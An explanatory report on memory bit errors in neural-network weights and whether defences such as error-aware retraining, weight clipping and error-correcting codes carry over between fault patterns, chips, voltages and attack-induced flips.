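# Whether Neural Network Defences Against Memory Faults Generalise Across Fault Patterns

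## What is a memory fault, and what would it mean for a defence to generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives useful outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or a plausible next word. The trained weights are stored in computer memory as bits, which the hardware reads whenever the network runs. A memory fault is a physical defect or disturbance that causes some of those bits to be read with the wrong value. A stored 0 that is read as 1, or the reverse, is called a bit error or bit flip. The fault pattern is where errors occur, how often, in which direction and for how long.

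Some of these errors come from lowering the memory's supply voltage to save energy. The power that memory draws while working falls with the square of that voltage. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) estimate that a network able to tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would let its on-chip memory use roughly 30% less energy. Other errors come from radiation, worn hardware or an attacker, and have no such benefit.

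Researchers have proposed many ways to keep a network accurate despite bit errors, and they often build or train a defence against one set of error locations. The defence generalises, or transfers, if it also works when errors occur elsewhere. Whether it does depends first on how much each bit contributes to the stored value.

### How a weight sits in memory

Networks are usually trained with real numbers, but many deployed networks are quantised, which means they store each weight as a small integer, with a scale that converts it back to a real number. For a weight w and a scale Δ, the memory holds the integer v = round(w / Δ), and the network computes with Δ × v. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.35 is stored as 35.

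Most hardware writes signed integers in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively. In an eight-bit integer the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 35 is 00100011 (32 + 2 + 1). Here is what a single flip does to it:

| Value of the flipped bit | Integer after the flip | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| −128 (sign bit) | −93 | −0.93 |
| 64 | 99 | 0.99 |
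| 32 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 51 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 1 (lowest bit) | 34 | 0.34 |

A bit flip changes a weight by the scale times the value of the bit, whatever the weight was beforehand. Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by 0.01. Flipping the sign bit, which is the most significant bit here, moves it by 1.28, about half the range that eight bits can represent at this scale. Rounding to the nearest integer during quantisation moves a weight by at most 0.005. Stutz and colleagues reported a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33.6 decibels for eight-bit quantisation and −0.65 decibels for random errors in 1% of the bits. The negative ratio means that the errors were larger overall than the weights.

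In floating-point formats, which store a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, the damage depends even more on which bit flips. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, one flip in the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 2^127. A flip in a fraction bit changes a value by at most half its size. An exponent bit that flips from 0 to 1 increases the value, while one that flips from 1 to 0 shrinks it towards zero. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models by flipping one chosen bit position in every number of the data under test. When that position was any of the lowest four fraction bits of bfloat16, the models' scores fell by less than 1%. The number of wrong bits is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless their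 positions are also known.

Besides the weights, memory holds the scales and, temporarily, the network's inputs and its activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. An error in a scale alters every weight that shares it. Experiments expose different parts of this data to errors, and the exposed part is called the fault domain. For instance, *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies language models with eight-bit weights and allows flips only in the integers of the linear layers, leaving out the scales, the word embeddings and the normalisation parameters.

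### What makes bits flip

Static RAM (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor chip, stores each bit in a pair of inverters that maintain each other's state. Small manufacturing differences between transistors give each cell what *MATIC* (Kim, Howe and colleagues, 2017) calls a "preferred state". This is harmless at the rated voltage, but at a low enough voltage, reading a cell can flip it to its preferred state, where it stays, so later reads return the same wrong value. On the *MATIC* test chip, whose memory was rated for 0.9 volts, errors began at 0.53 volts and every read failed at about 0.4. The same cells fail each time, and a cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at any lower one. These weak cells are usually scattered across the chip, but not always. Stutz and colleagues show a chip whose errors line up along columns. Low-voltage errors are normally accidental, although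 an attacker who gains control of the supply voltage can cause them deliberately.

Dynamic RAM (DRAM), the larger main memory, keeps each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the chip needs some nanoseconds to sense that charge. Lowering the voltage slows the signals, and shortening the wait leaves less time to sense the charge. Either way, the chip misreads the weakest cells. These errors are accidental and often clustered. *Understanding Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern DRAM Chips* (2017) reports that they gather at certain locations on a chip. In *EDEN*, Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) modelled the errors in some of their measurements as concentrated along rows or columns, and in others as dependent on the stored data. In their modules, lower voltage favoured flips from 1 to 0, and a shorter wait favoured flips from 0 to 1. The patterns stayed the same over days of continuous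 running as long as the temperature remained within 5 °C of its value during measurement.

Radiation errors are accidental, and their location changes from one strike to the next. A particle that strikes a cell leaves charge behind, which can flip the stored bit without damaging the cell. At ground level, neutrons cause most of these errors, according to *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (Gomi, Sato and colleagues, 2025). Whether a strike flips one bit or a small cluster seems to vary a good deal from chip to chip. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) reports that more than 40% of strikes flip several bits of the same word in SRAM with features below 40 nanometres, but *Trikarenos* (2024) records 18,786 memory errors in a neutron-beam test of a 28-nanometre chip, all of them single-bit. That test counted errors per protected word, so a strike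 across two neighbouring words would have appeared as two single-bit errors, which may explain part of the difference.

A stuck cell permanently holds 0 or 1, whatever the hardware writes to it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces such faults to defects that factory testing missed, weak structures that fail early in use, and ageing. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) notes that they are also common in memristive hardware, which stores a weight as the electrical resistance of a device. The damage is accidental, and more cells become stuck as the chip wears. Stuck cells may be isolated or clustered, since cells share circuitry. Ko and colleagues describe a driver circuit in stacked memory that serves 32 data bits per access and can corrupt all of them when it fails. A stuck cell causes an error only if the bit meant to be stored there has the opposite value,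 so the same damaged chip gives different bit errors for different networks.

Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory from software. Rapid, repeated access to one row of DRAM drains charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated this on the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors and used it to cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has since produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four such processors. Some of these flips occurred in groups too large for the built-in error correction to repair.

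An attacker can choose which Rowhammer errors to cause, but only from a limited set. In *HammerSim*, Goswami, Akram and colleagues (2026) hammered ordinary DRAM modules over 1,000 rounds and found tightly localised flips. These came from a finite pool of weak cells, each of which failed again only with some probability. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) reports that a single round of measurement misses a large fraction of the rows that show flips. Rowhammer patterns are therefore clustered and only partly fixed, because the same weak cells do not all flip every time.

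### Families of defence

Training with errors injects bit errors during training so that the network settles on weights where such errors do little harm. Limiting methods keep weights or activations within a narrow range or, as Koppula and colleagues do, replace any value outside the plausible range with zero. Other methods transform the stored model. Liu and Chen, for example, rotate the weights and activations by matching matrices, which spreads the influence of the most sensitive channels over many channels without changing the intended output. Error-correcting codes add check bits, commonly eight for every 64 bits of data, that let the hardware repair one wrong bit and detect two. Runtime checks look for signs of faults while the network is running. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares each layer's activation statistics with those of a clean network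 and resets the weights that look anomalous.

Each of these defences exploits a different regularity in the errors. Training on the measured errors of one chip exploits their exact locations. Limiting the size of weights doesn't depend on locations, because it limits how large a change any bit flip can make relative to the rest of the network. One would expect the second kind of defence to generalise better across fault patterns, but testing that prediction requires a measure of generalisation.

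### Robust test error and the kinds of transfer

The usual measure is robust test error: the share of test examples that a network misclassifies after an experimenter has injected bit errors. Its counterpart, clean test error, is the same share with the memory intact. One random fault pattern might be lucky, so researchers draw several. If the network misclassifies a share E₁ of the examples under the first pattern, E₂ under the second and so on up to E_K, then

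robust test error = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K) / K.

Stutz and colleagues use 50 random patterns and 9,000 test images. One of their eight-bit networks, carefully quantised but otherwise undefended, misclassified 4.3% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when its weights were intact. With 1% of the weight bits wrong, it misclassified 32%. (Guessing would give 90%.) For errors that an attacker chooses, Stutz and colleagues report the worst result over 80 runs of the attack instead of the mean. A robust test error of 10% is therefore typical performance when the errors are random, but the worst they found when an attacker chooses them.

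Suppose now that a defence keeps this number low for one fault pattern. Five changes of pattern recur in the literature.

The first test is another voltage on the same chip. Cells that fail at a higher voltage mostly fail at a lower one too, so the errors at the higher voltage are roughly a subset of those at the lower. Raising the voltage therefore removes errors and adds few new ones, but a network that has adapted to certain errors may do worse without them.

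Moving to another chip is a bigger change. Manufacturing variations differ between chips, so the weak cells are in unrelated places even if the bit error rate is the same. Stutz and colleagues assume this is also true of separate memory arrays within one chip.

The spatial arrangement of errors also matters, even at the same error rate. If an array 64 bits wide and 512 rows deep is filled row by row with eight-bit weights, each row holds eight weights, and each column holds the same bit position of 512 different weights. If every bit in one column of sign bits flips, 1 bit in 64 is wrong, or about 1.6%, and all 512 errors are of the worst kind. If 512 errors were scattered at random instead, only about 64 would hit sign bits.

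Adversarial errors usually involve far fewer bit flips than random errors, and the attacker chooses each flip for its effect. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. That bit error rate would look negligible in a table of random errors.

The last change is from errors in weights to errors in other stored data. The errors may be just as random and frequent as before, but they occur in inputs, activations or scales, to which the defence may never have been applied.

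A defence can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it "generalises" is incomplete unless it specifies the change. Stutz and colleagues trained networks with random errors in the weights while limiting the range of the weights layer by layer. On the measured error patterns of two real chips, these networks kept robust test error between 5.3% and 7.6%. But when 0.5% of the input bits were wrong, a network trained by nearly the same recipe misclassified 22.4% of the images, hardly better than the 22.8% for a network with limited weights and no error training. Also injecting errors into the inputs during training, at a rate of 0.1%, reduced this to 9.1%. Error-correcting codes have a different limit. The common kind can repair a single wrong bit anywhere in a word, from the lowest bit to the sign bit, on any chip and at any voltage, but it cannot repair two.

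## How are memory faults measured and simulated?

Some of the fault patterns used to test whether a defence works on new patterns come from measurements of real chips. Most come from a program that chooses bits to flip according to a rule, because simulated errors are easy to produce and can imitate any number of chips. The more closely the rule matches the way memory fails, the better a simulated test predicts how the defence will perform on real hardware.

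### Profiling a chip

Profiling a memory means finding which of its cells fail under given conditions. The experimenter writes known data into the memory, lowers the voltage or shortens the timing, reads the data back and records every cell whose bit has changed. Repeating this at several settings gives a map of failing cells for each setting.

In *MoRS*, Yüksel, Salami and colleagues (2021) used maps recorded in this way from the SRAM of FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reprogram. The voltage went down by 10 millivolts after each reading until the chip stopped working. One board, rated for 1 volt, gave errors between 0.6 and 0.54 volts. At the lowest working voltage it had 23,706 wrong bits, about 0.07% of the total, all in 10.2% of the memory blocks. The maps differed considerably between boards of the same model.

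Koppula and colleagues measured DRAM faults using a controller that can change a module's voltage and timing. To test a worst case, they filled two neighbouring rows at a time with opposite data, then read every bit after a shorter wait than the manufacturer specifies. They built their error models from eight modules. Profiling a complete 4-gigabyte module took under four minutes. A profile stays valid for days at a steady temperature, but the experimenter has to redo it as the chip ages. Errors also depend on the stored data, so Koppula and colleagues put the network's actual weights and inputs into the memory before profiling it.

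Stutz and colleagues call profiling expensive because it needs special equipment and expert knowledge and has to be repeated for every chip, memory array and voltage. At four minutes per module, it seems tolerable for a laboratory's own hardware but a serious burden for a mass-produced device, since a million modules would need about seven and a half years of testing time.

### Two chips with different patterns

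The SRAM measurements that Stutz and colleagues used come from accelerator chips, which are processors specialised for neural networks. The average error rate, taken over 32 memory arrays of 512 rows by 64 bits, rose exponentially as the voltage fell. Here are the measured rates for two of the chips, as percentages of all bits:

| Chip | All errors | 0-to-1 flips | 1-to-0 flips | Persistent errors |
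|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, higher voltage | 0.866 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.393 |
| 1, lower voltage | 2.744 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.223 |
| 2, high voltage | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.021 | 0.01 |
| 2, middle voltage | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.105 |
| 2, low voltage | 4.707 | 3.443 | 1.091 | 0.627 |

The two chips have similar error rates at some voltages but very different fault patterns. On chip 1 the errors look randomly scattered, and 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips are about equally common. On chip 2 the errors line up along columns, and at the middle voltage 0-to-1 flips outnumber 1-to-0 flips by more than four to one.

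The last column is a little puzzling. Stutz and colleagues describe most of the errors as persistent, meaning that the same cell fails on every read, but by their own figures persistent errors made up about 45% of the total on chip 1 and only 7% to 13% on chip 2. If those figures are right, many weak cells fail on only some reads. For example, if 2% of cells were weak and each failed on half of all reads, the average bit error rate would be 1%, but the set of weak cells that failed would vary between reads.

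To test a network on a measured map, Stutz and colleagues laid its weights across the map in order and flipped the bits that landed on failing cells. They repeated this with the weights shifted by various amounts and averaged the results, since real systems may place the weights differently. Their main network has about 44 million weight bits and the map of chip 2 has about one million, so the map would have to repeat about 42 times to cover the network. The shifts therefore change how the weights line up with one chip's weak cells, but don't show how results would vary between chips.

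### The random error model

Most simulations don't use a measured map at all. An error model is a probability distribution from which a program draws fault patterns, and the simplest one treats every bit alike. The version that Stutz and colleagues use works as follows:

1. For every bit of every weight, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Flip the bit if u is at most p, the chosen bit error rate.
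3. To simulate another voltage on the same chip, keep all the numbers u and change p.
4. To simulate another chip, draw new numbers.

Suppose four bits receive the random numbers 0.004, 0.31, 0.018 and 0.75, and each bit flips if its number is at most p. At p = 1%, only the first bit flips. At p = 2.5%, the first and third flip. Lowering p can therefore only remove errors. This matches the real chips, on which the errors at a higher voltage were a subset of those at a lower one. A program that drew new numbers for each value of p would lose this property and would in effect test a different chip at each voltage.

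The model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every cell and in both directions. Chip 1 roughly fits this description, but chip 2 doesn't. Stutz and colleagues justify the simplification by arguing that a more detailed model needs measurements from individual chips, and that a defence built on such a model might overfit to those few chips. This is a reasonable argument for using the simple model to build a defence, but a weaker one for using it to test a defence, because a test on uniform errors can't reveal a weakness to errors concentrated in columns.

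Even for uniform errors, papers define the error rate differently. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for dividing a network among several small processors, simulates faults by selecting each weight or activation with a given probability and flipping exactly one of its bits. A rate of 1% therefore means that 1% of the numbers contain an error, or 0.125% of the bits if each number has eight. In the bit-by-bit model, a rate of 1% means that each bit flips with 1% probability, so about 7.7% of eight-bit numbers (1 − 0.99⁸) contain at least one error, and a number can contain more than one. Two results reported at a rate of 1% can thus differ eightfold in the number of flipped bits.

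### Models with structure

Koppula and colleagues wanted to imitate particular DRAM modules on other computers, so they wrote four error models. In a DRAM array, a bitline is the wire shared by a column of cells and a wordline is the wire that opens a row. Each model has one parameter for how many cells are weak and one or two for how often a weak cell fails:

| Model | Where the errors fall | Parameters |
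|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uniformly across a bank of memory | P, the share of weak cells; F_A, the chance that a weak cell fails |
| 1 | More on some bitlines than others | P_B and F_B, the same two quantities for each bitline B |
| 2 | More on some wordlines than others | P_W and F_W, the same two quantities for each wordline W |
| 3 | Uniformly, but depending on the stored bit | P, the share of weak cells; F_V1 and F_V0, the chances that a weak cell fails when it holds a 1 or a 0 |

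In Model 0, the bit error rate is P × F_A, where P is the fraction of cells that are weak and F_A is the probability that a weak cell fails. If 2% of cells are weak and fail half the time, as in the earlier example, the bit error rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. The bitline pattern can be caused by variation between the amplifiers that sense each column, or by the layout of the chip, because some bitlines are further than others from the circuit that selects the row.

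Koppula and colleagues chose among the models by maximum likelihood. For each model, they looked for the parameter values that made the observed errors most probable, then picked the model that gave those errors the highest probability. If errors were spread uniformly across 64 columns, for example, the chance of ten errors all falling in the same column would be about 1 in 64⁹, or one in 18 quadrillion. A model with one very weak bitline would make that result quite likely, so maximum likelihood would select it over the uniform model.

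Likelihood alone tends to favour the more complicated model. Model 1 is equivalent to Model 0 when every bitline has the same parameters, so its best fit can never be worse. When two models fit about equally well, Koppula and colleagues choose Model 0 if it is one of them, because injecting errors with it was 1.3 times faster. They consider Model 0 a reasonable substitute for Model 1 when the share of weak cells is similar on all bitlines and the failure probabilities differ by less than 0.05.

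They then checked the models against hardware. They ran LeNet, a small image classifier, on real DRAM from three manufacturers at reduced voltage and timing, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy in a simulation using Model 0, which fitted those modules best. The accuracies were very similar, and the simulation was 80 to 90 times faster than their test hardware. This is good evidence that a uniform model can predict a network's accuracy on real memory when the errors are close to uniform. It is much weaker evidence about the bitline and wordline models, or about large networks.

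### Why the error rate is not enough

A short calculation shows how much the pattern can matter at a fixed rate. Take eight-bit weights with scale Δ, and flip every bit independently with probability p. For a bit worth 2^k, the squared change in the weight is Δ² × 4^k. Adding up the eight bits gives the average squared error per weight, if we ignore the rare cases in which two bits of the same weight flip:

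average squared error ≈ Δ² × p × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 + 16,384) = 21,845 × Δ² × p.

The top bit contributes 16,384 of the 21,845, or 75%. The next bit contributes 19%, and the other six together contribute 6%.

Now keep the number of flips the same but put all of them in top bits. There are eight bits per weight, so the top bit must flip with probability 8p, which gives

average squared error = Δ² × 8p × 16,384 = 131,072 × Δ² × p.

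This is six times as large. If all the flips were in the lowest bits instead, the squared error would be 8 × Δ² × p, about 2,700 times smaller than for uniform flips. The bit error rate is the same in all three cases.

A memory with weak columns can produce either extreme, because one column can hold the same bit position of many weights. If a single weak column is equally likely to hold any of the eight positions, the squared error averaged over many chips is the same as for uniform errors. But individual chips differ greatly, because one in eight gets all its errors in top bits, and its network may fail while the average over chips looks acceptable.

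Koppula and colleagues saw roughly this when they tested ResNet101, an image classifier with 101 layers, under all four fault models. Accuracy fell earliest and most steeply under the bitline model, especially with 32-bit floating-point numbers. They traced this to the alignment of the data in memory, which put the top bits of different values on the same bitline. Under the wordline model, the four-bit version was the most fragile, because a weak row holds more values when each value takes up fewer bits.

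*MoRS* describes a similar case in SRAM, where most of the measured faults lay in the first cells of each row. With only the bit order changed, LeNet-5, another version of the same small classifier, lost more accuracy when its weights were stored with the top bit first than with the lowest bit first.

Yüksel and colleagues also measured how misleading it can be to simulate errors as uniform. They used 2,000 blocks of real SRAM to build a model that reproduces how many rows in a block are faulty, how many errors each row has and how far apart those errors are. Their program generates a block row by row, compares its columns with the real data and discards it unless the similarity exceeds 80%. For comparison, they scattered errors uniformly within randomly chosen blocks, keeping the total number of errors and the share of faulty blocks the same. They then ran two small image classifiers with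 errors from each model and with real errors from SRAM held out for testing.

Simulating uniform errors gave accuracies up to 23.2 percentage points away from those under real errors. The fitted model was off by at most 6.21 points, and on average it came 3.21 times closer. Yüksel and colleagues found that the gap between the two error models grew when the network was less resilient. With one-bit weights, which errors barely affected, both came within 0.03 points of the real result. The exact figures may not carry over to modern networks, because the networks tested were small and the eight-bit version of LeNet-5 reached only 83% accuracy even without errors. But the results show that a simulation with the right number of errors, even in the right number of blocks, can give the wrong accuracy.

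### Where in the system to inject errors

Besides a pattern, the experimenter has to choose where in the system to introduce the errors. The quickest option is software-level injection, in which a program changes the stored weights or activations and then runs the network as usual. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into a quantiser that turns real numbers into stored integers, a selector that picks the locations, and an error model that determines how the selected values change. The selector can imitate permanent faults by always returning the same locations, or temporary ones by drawing new locations.

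*RAPID-DNN* also works at this level, and lets the experimenter restrict flips to the lowest bit, the high-order bits or the sign bit. *TreeFI* (2026) is one of several methods that inject a statistical sample of the possible faults instead of trying each one. These methods are meant to match the results of exhaustive injection under the same fault model. A match shows that the sample is adequate, but it can't show that the fault model resembles the hardware.

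Instruction-level injection changes values inside a processor while it executes a program. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU) while it ran six language models with up to 3.2 billion weights. Registers are the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction is working on. A flip could have no effect, silently change the output or crash the program. Software-level injection mainly shows errors in the data, so it is of little use for studying crashes.

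*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) applies the same technique to training, injecting errors into the instructions that multiply matrices. It rejects software-level injection, arguing that such faults don't spread realistically through the computation. Its experiments use higher error rates than those reported for real training systems, so they are best read as stress tests.

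A still more detailed method simulates the circuit itself, usually at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data move between the chip's registers on every clock cycle. Simulating the full chip this way is extremely slow. *ENFOR-SA*, by Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), saves most of that time by simulating in detail only the small piece of a matrix multiplication that the fault hits, and running the rest of the network as ordinary software. It applies to systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-and-add units found in many AI chips. On average it was 6% slower than software-level injection and 569 times faster than simulating the whole chip. This speed made it possible to inject nearly 42 million faults across ten image classifiers.

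Tonetto and colleagues argue that software-level injection is often unrealistic because one flipped bit in a register can corrupt several outputs, whereas a program that flips a bit in a layer's output corrupts just one. But they say less detailed hardware models are sufficient for storage such as on-chip memories and input buffers, which includes much of the memory this report covers. If a weight is wrong in memory, every calculation that reads it gets the same wrong value, and a program can reproduce this exactly by changing the weight. Errors in temporary copies are harder to imitate because only some of the calculations may use the damaged copy.

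The most realistic test is to put the hardware in a beam of neutrons. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed two types of NVIDIA GPU to a beam about a hundred million times as intense as natural radiation at sea level. Their tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. They kept the rate below one error per thousand runs, so that two strikes were unlikely to affect the same run. Researchers can observe a fault's effect on the output in a beam test, but not where in the chip the fault began.

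They therefore tried to reproduce the beam results by injecting faults at the instruction level. When a GPU multiplied matrices in the beam, a single strike usually corrupted several elements of the result, whereas an injected single-bit flip always corrupted exactly one. To match the beam more closely, they added faults that replace an entire value with a random one, and faults that alter the results of 32 parallel threads at once, as an error in the scheduling circuits can do. On YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, a mixture of these faults and single-bit flips produced a share of misdetections close to that in the beam. The mixture's share was 8.66 times that of single-bit flips alone with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times with 16-bit numbers.

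Multiplying every software-level result by 8.66 would be a mistake. The beam tests covered faults in the GPU's computing and scheduling circuits and its on-chip memory, but not in its main memory, where large networks keep most of their weights. The YOLOv3 tests ran with error correction on, which removed many of the simple memory errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also injected faults only on images for which the beam had already caused misdetections, so the simulation used a different mix of images from the beam tests. The study is strong evidence against using single-bit flips to represent every fault in a processor, but weaker evidence against using them to represent faults in stored weights. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier tool, Ares, whose software-level results agreed with measurements on real silicon.

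## Does training on one chip's errors protect against other patterns?

Training on one chip's errors makes sense if its weak memory cells give the same wrong value on every read, because an engineer can then record those errors once and include them in every training step. The network learns weights that give good answers from that damaged memory. Training does not reward good answers from any other memory, so it is unclear in advance whether the protection carries over.

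### Learning around known errors

*MATIC* applies this idea to SRAM. To prepare a chip, Kim and colleagues set its weight memory to the intended low voltage, wrote to and read every address, and recorded where each failing cell was and which value it returned. From this map they built two masks for each weight. One sets a bit to 0 if its cell always returns 0, and the other sets a bit to 1 if its cell always returns 1. Each training step then goes as follows:

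1. Round every weight to the integer that the memory would hold.
2. Apply the masks, so that every weight takes the value that the faulty memory would return.
3. Run the network on training examples with these values and measure how wrong its outputs are.
4. Work out how each weight should change to reduce that error, and update the weights, adding back the fraction that rounding removed.

The fraction matters because one update is usually much smaller than the gap between consecutive integers. If rounding always discarded the fraction, most updates would have no effect.

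Kim and colleagues tested the method on their own chip, which had 9 kilobytes of SRAM. At the rated 0.9 volts, a small network misread 9.4% of handwritten digits. At 0.5 volts, where 28% of the memory cells failed, an ordinary network misread 70.7% and an adapted one 13.0%. At 0.46 volts the figures were 84.0% and 15.6%. The network had only about 3,500 weights, because Kim and colleagues chose compact designs with little spare capacity. Even so, the adapted network could work around very many errors in known places. At 0.5 volts the memory used about a fifth of its normal energy.

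In these results, the network always ran with the errors it had trained on. Temperature changes which cells fail, so Kim and colleagues adjusted the voltage to keep the errors the same. In each weight memory, they used eight cells on the verge of failing as warning canaries. Between runs of the network, a controller lowers the voltage in small steps until a canary returns the wrong value, then raises it by one step and restores the canaries. The canaries fail before the cells that matter more, and the network can tolerate a few extra errors in them. In a test chamber, the controller adjusted the voltage as the temperature went from −15 °C to 90 °C.

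The canaries keep the chip's faults close to the pattern used in training, so the network never has to transfer to a very different one. This works well for a single chip at a single operating point, but it doesn't help a second chip whose weak cells are elsewhere.

### Raising the error rate in steps

For DRAM, Koppula and colleagues found that training sometimes failed altogether if they introduced a high error rate at the start. Their solution, curricular retraining, starts with a network that already works and raises the error rate from zero to the target in steps, every two passes through the training data. The errors affect only the forward pass, which computes the network's outputs. The backward pass, which computes the updates, uses reliable memory.

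Ten to fifteen passes of retraining were enough to raise the tolerable bit error rate five to ten times, and retraining ResNet101 took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. Retraining ResNet101 at the full error rate from the beginning was worse than not retraining it. Koppula and colleagues also ran a retrained LeNet on a real memory module. It kept its accuracy with the supply voltage about 0.25 volts below the normal 1.35, and with the wait before a read cut by 4.5 nanoseconds from the normal 12.5.

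In one experiment, they retrained ResNet101 with errors from an error model that closely matched the DRAM device under test, and separately with errors from one that matched it poorly. They then measured the error rate at which accuracy fell to 89%, compared with 93% to 94% with reliable memory at eight bits or more. Retraining with the closely matched model raised that error rate more than tenfold, while retraining with the poorly matched one gave little improvement over no retraining.

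The two versions of training differed both in how errors tend to be arranged and in exactly where they fell. Training with the wrong arrangement was enough to lose most of the benefit. This result comes from only one network and one pair of models, and the size of the loss presumably depends on how poor the fit is. But another finding by Koppula and colleagues supports it. Retraining didn't improve accuracy on reliable memory, and they concluded that retraining adapts the network to the device's errors and doesn't make it better in general.

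### A network trained on a single pattern

In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) tested transfer more directly. They simulated one fault pattern with errors in 2.5% of the weight bits and used it at every step of training, a method they call PattBET. They then tested the network on the same pattern, on a 1% subset of it, which imitates the same chip at a higher voltage, and on random patterns.

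Some of the networks also had weight clipping, which in this case kept every weight between −0.15 and 0.15 during training. The table shows robust test error on CIFAR-10, and includes networks that had no training with bit errors at all:

| Training | Errors in the test | 1% of bits wrong | 2.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Training pattern or its subset | 14.14% | 7.87% |
| Fixed pattern and clipping | Training pattern or its subset | 8.50% | 7.41% |
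| Fixed pattern and clipping | Random patterns | 12.09% | 61.59% |
| Clipping only | Random patterns | 13.08% | 61.20% |
| Neither | Random patterns | 32.05% | 89.01% |

Fixed-pattern training works well against the pattern used in training. The trained network misclassifies 7.87% of images despite about 1.1 million wrong bits, while a network with neither defence does little better than guessing.

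The benefit disappears on random patterns. At 2.5%, the network with fixed-pattern training and clipping has almost the same error as the network with clipping only. At 1%, its error is one percentage point lower, but the clipping-only result varied between patterns with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so this gap is weak evidence of a benefit. Any tolerance the network has for unfamiliar errors seems to come from the clipping.

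More surprisingly, in the first row, lowering the bit error rate from 2.5% to 1% removes about 660,000 errors and adds none, yet the share of misclassified images nearly doubles. An engineer who raised the voltage to be safe would make this network less accurate. Clipping reduces the increase in misclassified images to about one percentage point.

### The same test on real chips

Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with the measured maps of the two chips described earlier, using only the persistent errors, which recur on every read. Each chip was tested at two voltages. For chip 1, 0.39% of bits had persistent errors at the higher voltage and 1.22% at the lower. For chip 2 the rates were 0.1% and 0.63%. These are the robust test errors:

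| Training pattern | Clipping | Tested at the higher voltage | Tested at the lower voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, lower voltage | No | 9.52% | 7.20% |
| Chip 1, lower voltage | Yes | 7.67% | 6.52% |
| Chip 1, higher voltage | No | 5.77% | 67.87% |
| Chip 1, higher voltage | Yes | 5.94% | 30.96% |
| Chip 2, lower voltage | No | 85.84% | 10.76% |
| Chip 2, lower voltage | Yes | 12.02% | 8.70% |

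The paper also gives results for networks trained on chip 2 at the higher voltage, but the table above omits them because the figures look transposed. As printed, the networks misclassify 90% of images on the pattern they were trained on and do well on a larger pattern not used in training.

Each network does best at the voltage it was trained for. On chip 1, a network trained at the higher voltage remains vulnerable to the cells that fail only at the lower one. Even with clipping, it misclassifies 30.96% of images at the lower voltage, whereas a network with clipping and no error training misclassified 23.85% when 1.5% of its bits were wrong at random. Training on a fixed pattern may therefore reduce a network's tolerance of new errors. But the difference could be due to chance, because the test used a single placement of the weights in memory and the simulated experiment showed no such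 loss.

The result is much worse for chip 2 than for chip 1. Without clipping, raising chip 2's voltage reduces a working network to near guessing, even though it removes about five-sixths of the persistent errors. When one of the chip's weak columns starts working again, many weights can change by the same large amount at once. This would explain the difference between the chips, though Stutz and colleagues didn't test it.

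Using only persistent errors makes the test easier than real operation. By the measured rates, most of chip 2's errors come and go between reads, and no fixed map can describe those. *MATIC* assumes that a failed cell returns the same value on every read. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this was close enough to true on their chip, but it looks much less true of chip 2.

### Why fewer errors can do more harm

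A made-up example shows how a network can come to depend on an error. Suppose a weight is a four-bit unsigned integer, and the network works best when it is 13, or 1101. A faulty cell always flips the first bit, which is worth 8, when it is read, so a stored 13 reads as 0101, or 5. Training with this error therefore leads to a stored value of 5, which reads as 13. If the voltage then rises and the cell recovers, the network reads 5, which is wrong by more than half of the weight's range, even though the memory now works perfectly.

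Many real weak cells return a fixed value instead of reversing the stored bit, which makes a second kind of dependence possible. For example, if a weight should be 2 (0010 in binary) but the bit worth 4 always reads as 1, the network reads 6, and no stored value can make it read 2. If a neighbouring weight of 8 feeds the same sum, training can lower it to 4, keeping the total at 10. When the cell recovers, the first weight reads 2 again but the neighbour is still 4, so the total drops to 6. Kim and colleagues describe this sort of compensation, with the whole network adjusting to the errors.

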